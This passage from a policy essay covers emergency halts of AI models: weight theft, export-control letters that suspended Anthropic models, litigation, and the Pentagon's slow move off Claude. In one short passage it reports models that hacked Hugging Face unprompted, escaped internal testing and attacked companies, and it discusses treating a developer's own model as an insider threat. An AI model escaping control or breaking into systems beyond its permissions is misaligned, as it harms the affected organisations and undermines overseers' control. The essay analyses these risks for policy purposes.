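| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

No person helped the models during the attacks. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) points out that this came soon after April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

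The institute had already raised its estimate of how fast models' hacking abilities were improving before then. It measures these abilities by the length of the tasks that models can complete reliably, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second.

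There are good reasons not to treat Zero Energy as a test of whether model weights could be stolen. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A developer has staff on duty, who can use the same models to look for weaknesses first. After breaking in, a thief would also have to get a terabyte of data out of the network.

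The institute also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Its results are a fair guide to what a thief could do with the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra, since a thief can remove the safeguards too, but not to what a member of the public could do with the model.

Weaker models are already helping ordinary criminals. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that AI had removed much of the advantage in labour and tools that state-backed hackers once had over individuals. The cases it described involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and it found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. A developer that prepared in 2024 for attacks by criminals may therefore face criminals who can do some of what RAND expected only states to do.

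The attacker could also be one of the developer's own models. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July without anyone telling them to, and *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had escaped internal testing and hacked companies too. A model running on the developer's systems is much closer to the weights than an outsider, so the developer has to treat it as a possible insider threat.

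### What a thief still needs

A thief needs expensive hardware to run a very large model, although less than people might expect. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory. Eight of them have 1,128 gigabytes, which barely holds a terabyte of weights and leaves little room for the conversations themselves, so 16 would be more practical. At $2 an hour each, they would cost:

16 × $2 × 24 = $768 a day

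That would discourage a hobbyist but not a criminal group, a company or a government. Serving millions of people would take thousands of chips, which a thief would have trouble hiding. The NTIA, a US telecommunications agency, says that among models whose weights are already public, large or heavily used ones are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which matters for legal measures such as takedown requests.

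The thief also needs software that matches the model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections. RAND doubts this is much of an obstacle, because the architecture takes little information to describe, many employees know it, and an expert might be able to work it out from the weights.

The stolen model also never gets the developer's improvements. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that the know-how behind a model is spread across code, documents, experiments and people, whereas weights can be isolated as a single digital item. Someone who takes only the weights gets a finished model without most of the knowledge needed to build the next one. A rival developer could still train the stolen model further or distil it into its own, so this mostly limits thieves who have no research staff.

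A stolen model also loses its advantage as free ones improve. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in hacking skills. By 2026 the gap had narrowed to about four months, according to The Decoder. If the gap stayed that size, a stolen leading model would be better than freely available ones for only about four months. But a criminal could do a lot of damage in that time, and the institute warned that open-weight models might take longer to match the latest jumps.

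The risk of getting caught depends on what the thief does with the model.

| Use of the stolen weights | Hardware the thief needs | Chance of discovery | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model in secret | A few servers | Low | Only the thief, unless somebody finds the servers |
| Selling access to it | Possibly a large data centre | High | The data centre's owner or the police |
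| Publishing the files | Almost none | Almost certain | Nobody, once others have downloaded them |

A developer could probably recognise its stolen model on a public service by sending it test questions and comparing the answers. Fear of discovery may therefore deter a company that wants to sell the model openly. It is unlikely to deter an intelligence agency, which would have no reason to let outsiders use the model, or someone who publishes the files anonymously.

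### What a halt can still do after a theft

During a theft, the most useful switch is the one that blocks outgoing traffic, because refusing customers' requests does not stop files from leaving through another part of the network. If the files are transferred at 10 megabits a second, the developer has nine days to interrupt the transfer before the thief has the complete model. At 1 gigabit a second, it has about two hours, less than half the time Anthropic took to withdraw Fable 5.

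After a model's weights are stolen, the developer can still halt nearly every running copy. If the developer runs 10,000 copies and the thief runs one, a halt stops 99.99% of them. This is enough when the danger comes from wide public use. If someone had stolen the GPT-4o update that flattered its users, OpenAI's withdrawal of the update would still have protected almost everyone. But if the danger is hacking, the 99.99% figure is misleading, because the remaining copy belongs to someone who has already committed a serious crime, has no need to keep the safeguards, and can make more copies.

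Switching off a stolen model could even make matters worse. The AI Security Institute regards the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, because they can use the strongest closed models before attackers have anything comparable. A theft ends that advantage over at least one attacker. If someone stole Mythos 5's weights and Anthropic then switched the model off, the organisations in Project Glasswing would lose their best tool for finding flaws in their own software, while the thief would still have it. Anthropic might do better to leave Mythos 5 running and give more defenders access.

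## Who may order a shutdown and what using it costs

A developer doesn't need permission to withdraw its own model, though it may owe its customers a refund. A government needs either the developer's agreement or a law that lets it order the shutdown. Aviation authorities have such a law, but in June 2026 the US government had none written for AI, so it used export controls. Lawyers disagree about whether those controls cover a model that never leaves its servers.

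### How an "is informed" letter works

Unlike an airline, Anthropic held no permission that the government could suspend, so the Commerce Department instead told the company that it now needed a licence, which it did not have.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most US export controls. To change the rules for everyone, it may have to publish a proposal and wait for comments. But it can also tell one company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now requires a licence. The company must then stop the export or apply for a licence. In the June letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

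According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS had fairly regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered every foreign national. It was also the first time the government had enforced export controls against access to an AI model, according to Rozenshtein.

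Few people have to agree before BIS sends such a letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that these departments did not have to approve the letter to Anthropic. S&P Global (2026) reports that no other department reviewed it.

The Harvard Law Review essay examines the two legal provisions the department cited. One is a rule about military-intelligence users in listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. This rule is a strange basis for an order that also covered civilians from unlisted countries, such as a Canadian accountant, and the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models served. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It is closer to what the government wanted, but it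 still applies only to exports.

### Is using a model from abroad an export?

The answer depends on what the foreign user is treated as having received. Rozenshtein considers whether it is the model's weights, its answers, or access to the running model.

Model weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that such a control might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The Biden administration put model weights on the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in 2025.

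A model's answers could also count as technology. The export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so working code for a cyberattack might qualify, but a translated restaurant menu would not. This theory would justify requiring Anthropic to keep dangerous answers from foreigners, but the letter required a licence for the models as a whole. Rozenshtein says such a broad ban makes sense only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch the dangerous answers. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the filters could be trusted to do so.

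The rule that treats foreign nationals inside the United States like customers abroad covers only a "release" of technology or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access that does not reveal the underlying technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Fable 5's users receive text and never see its weights, architecture or code, so the Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the exchange as a release.

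Members of the House of Representatives apparently also doubted that existing law covered remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology remotely. The bill had not become law when Lutnick sent his letter.

The government's best reply is that a foreign company could distill Claude by training its own model on Claude's answers, so access to Claude may amount to a slow export of its abilities. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. A skilled engineer can, with much effort, work back from object code to something like the source. Yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States cover source code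 but not object code. If the chance of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make a chat with a model one.

This comparison works well for an ordinary user but less well for Alibaba, which had 151 million exchanges with Claude in about three months. A company that collects answers on that scale acquires some of the model's abilities. This is a reason to require licences for very large customers or named companies, as BIS had done with its letters on chips, but it does not justify cutting off a foreigner who asks one question.

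Other laws are no better suited to ordering a shutdown than export controls. The president's emergency economic powers reach further in some ways, and the Treasury already uses them to restrict certain cloud services to Russia. But they exempt "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no equivalent of an "is informed" letter. Export rules have a similar exemption for widely disseminated software. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic could plausibly have relied on that exemption, though the government could reply that Anthropic had disseminated only the model's answers, not the software.

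Three days after the letter, before its text was public, Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible. The Harvard Law Review essay, written with the text available, called that authority novel and uncertain. The essay has the stronger argument on access, which is what the order stopped.

### A lawsuit that came too late to matter

Legion LegalTech, an American company that builds legal software, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and called the model integral to building and running its product. Legion argued that the order went beyond the export-control statute and that a model's answers are exempt informational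 material.

The government lifted the order a week later. No ruling in the case appears to have been reported since, so whether remote access is an export remains unsettled. A judge might now dismiss the case because there is no order left to cancel. Legion could reply that the government may issue another. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

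Those commitments go beyond the bypass that Amazon found. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter that partly restored Mythos 5 on 26 June also mentioned cooperation on "releases", without explaining what that meant. The government thus used a temporary order about two models to gain some influence over future ones.

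An order that lasts 18 days can achieve its purpose before a court reviews it, especially if the developer doesn't sue at once. Anthropic had good reason to negotiate instead, because it needed Commerce's consent to bring the models back. A customer did sue, but it had less at stake than Anthropic and knew less about the technical dispute.

In a letter of 18 June, House members described the order as apparently a significant new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

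### Should a government have this power?

The administration's case rests mainly on the need for speed. If a bypass let foreign attackers use Fable 5 as a weapon, waiting months for a new rule would have been reckless. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, described the order as a reluctant last resort. Kessler told the committee that the government had made its own evaluation of the risk, and that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call". The 737 MAX case supports him up to a point, since the US regulator waited for firm evidence after the first crash, and a second aircraft then crashed.

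But a fast order can still be public. The grounding of the MAX took effect immediately, and the regulator published the order, stated its reasons and named the court that could review it. Commerce could have published at least a summary of its evidence a few days after the letter, when the models were already off and the delay could no longer do harm. Some of the evidence may have been secret. That would explain why Commerce left parts out, but not why it gave Anthropic only a verbal account, which is all the company said it had received by the evening of 12 June.

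Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block a model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for this in an essay days before the letter. He wanted the government to act on third-party assessments, with protection against political favouritism. In its statement on the order, Anthropic asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It added that if a narrow bypass were enough to justify a recall, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new models, because every current safeguard has some weakness of that kind.

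Anthropic would benefit from such a process, but that does not make the proposal a bad one. Its main gap is that Anthropic did not say how quickly the process should work. An outside assessment of a bypass could take weeks, during which a dangerous model might remain available. A statute could solve this by allowing an immediate halt that expires unless an assessor confirms the danger within, say, ten days. With such a statute, Anthropic's critics in the government would still have got the shutdown on 12 June, and Anthropic would have had a hearing before the end of the month.

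The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, objected that the power was arbitrary. Earlier in June the president had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order made this voluntary and ruled out any compulsory licence or approval. R Street argued that the letter to Anthropic imposed the approval system that the president had just rejected, with fewer protections and no published criteria. The government had also taken no action against GPT-5.5, although the same technique worked on it.

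R Street also argued that export controls need physical chokepoints, such as warehouses that inspectors can visit. This is true when the aim is to block only foreigners, because they can disguise their location and an American can forward an answer to anyone. But if a government is willing to cut off every user, the server is an effective chokepoint.

R Street is more persuasive when it warns that the letter will become a standing tool that any administration could use against a company it dislikes. Kessler came close to confirming this in July, when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer take part in a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal". OpenAI had already limited its release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't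 "quite the process that we think is optimal".

An official who believes these models are dangerous could reasonably count OpenAI's cooperation as a success, since it protected the public without an order. But nobody can appeal a request. The more often companies comply with requests because they remember what happened to Anthropic, the less outsiders will know about how the government uses its power to shut models down.

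### What the June shutdown cost

Among customers, security teams probably had the most to lose. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 further organisations earlier in June, and many companies with access were using it to find flaws in their own software. They lost Mythos 5 for at least 14 days, and foreign partners waited longer. Two days after the ban began, more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift it. They wrote that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

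Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, told Bloomberg Government that the ban shortened the limited time defenders have to prepare before attackers learn to use such models fully. She also expected a broad restriction to push people towards workarounds that are harder to see. A lawyer who spoke anonymously was more worried that the next developer might stop sharing its models with government testers if the results could lead to a sudden ban.

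These are informed opinions, and nobody quoted there said how many flaws went unrepaired or how much money was lost. Two weeks is a short interruption in most companies' security work, and Mythos Preview apparently remained available to its early users. The harm would have been much greater if the shutdown had lasted as long as the MAX grounding.

Legion described a more serious loss. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports the company's claim that each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive. But the model had been on sale for only three days, and a claim in a lawsuit is weak evidence of how much the loss harmed the company.

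### How long the US government took to give up Claude

A better test of dependence began on 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. PBS reported that most agencies had to stop at once and that the Pentagon had six months, while DW reported a six-month period for the Pentagon and other agencies. The order applied to customers, not to Anthropic, so each agency had to stop using Claude and find a replacement.

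| Date in 2026 | Days after the order | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 3 | The State, Treasury and Health departments say they have stopped using Claude |
| 17 March | 18 | The Pentagon says it needs more than a month just to start replacing Claude in the Iran operations |
| 26 March | 27 | A court blocks the president's order |
| 27 August | 181 | Six months have passed since the order |
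| 10 September | 195 | The Pentagon has moved about 90% of its classified work to other models |
| Mid-October | About 230 | A Pentagon contractor says the department no longer uses Claude |

Civilian departments stopped using Claude within days, as Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* reported. They had used it for tasks such as programming and office automation, according to FedScoop, and another model can do most of this adequately. The replacement was not always as good. The State Department moved its internal chatbot to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* called outdated.

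The civilian halt was also temporary. After the court's decision in March, the GSA, which buys technology for much of the government, restored Anthropic's products to their earlier status. In September it was still offering agencies Claude for $1 per user, and *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reports that the offer would last until the end of October. This does not show how many departments went back to Claude.

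The Pentagon found it much harder to stop using Claude. Its forces reportedly used the model in the war with Iran even after the president's order (Ticong, 2026, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*). In mid-March its chief digital officer, Cameron Stanley, said that just starting the switch would take more than a month (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*). The department missed its six-month deadline. On 10 September Emil Michael, the official in charge of the switch, said that the Maven targeting system had moved to other models months earlier and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

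The Pentagon took six months to replace Claude, but it could have turned off its own copies on the first day if it had been willing to work without a model. When China grounded the MAX in March 2019, its airlines switched 256 flights to other aircraft on the first day, because they had other types and crews who could fly them. The Pentagon had only one advanced model on its classified networks. Michael later said that having only one was a mistake, regardless of the dispute.

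He also said the change had "been great", and that users of Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir, the contractor that runs Maven, agreed that the change had not hampered operations. Both he and Palantir had an interest in saying so. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could do as much as four hours on government systems, but blamed the missing connections to email and other software more than the choice of model.

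An emergency halt would be hard to order when users depend on a model in this way. If a hospital needs six months to replace the model and a regulator wants it off tonight, the regulator can exempt the hospital, delay the order, or leave the hospital to cope without it. The first two options leave the model running. A regulator who expects people to die under the third may not give the order, even though the shutdown itself would take only minutes.

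### Do shutdowns drive customers to models without a switch?

Critics of the June order argue that each use of the switch makes the next one less effective, because customers who fear losing a model will download open weights or insist on a copy of a closed model on their own machines, so that nobody can take it away. R Street called the order an effective advertisement for other countries to build their own AI. The European Commission said the order was a reason to "strengthen its technological sovereignty", according to Tech Brew, and some European lawmakers spoke of an American kill switch.

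A small calculation shows why the size of the effect matters. Suppose that each halt moves 5% of the remaining use to models without a switch. After ten halts, the share that a switch can still reach is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, or 60%

If each halt moves only 0.5%, the share is still about 95% after ten halts. The first figure would be a good reason to save the switch for real emergencies, while the second would hardly matter.

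Politicians' statements are not enough to distinguish these two cases, since a minister can call for European AI and then renew an American contract. In the best-documented moves, organizations switched from one closed model to another. The State Department chose OpenAI, the Pentagon turned to OpenAI, xAI and Google, and Notion moved its customers' agents from Fable 5 to another Claude model within hours of the June shutdown.

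These moves are weaker evidence against the argument than they look. Two of the three customers are part of the US government, which has little to fear from a US export order. A French ministry that replaced Claude with ChatGPT could still lose access if the Commerce Department sent a letter. The Pentagon had also made sure it ran its own copies of Claude before the dispute began, so it did not need open weights to stop a developer from switching the model off. Notion needed a replacement that night, and its quickest option was a model it already offered.

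Large organisations also move slowly. The Pentagon took more than six months to change suppliers under a presidential order, so a European government that decided in June to run its own model might well still be working on it in December. Anyone counting such switches also has to ask why they happened, because open-weight models are often cheaper and let customers keep their data in-house. A bank that switches for those reasons would probably have done so without the June order.

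Fear of a sudden shutdown affects what at least one large customer buys. When the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic in September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down unexpectedly during military operations. He meant models stopped by their own safety restrictions, not ones switched off by the developer, but a general would dislike both. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Other developers will have noticed, and may offer important customers copies that nobody outside the customer's organization can turn off.

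The same fear can also make a halt less damaging by prompting customers to arrange a backup. Michael's main lesson from the dispute was that the Pentagon should have several models, partly because the best one changes so often. A customer with a tested second supplier can lose its first one without much disruption, so a regulator can order a halt with less fear of the consequences. This works only if the second model does not share the fault or dangerous ability that led to the order.
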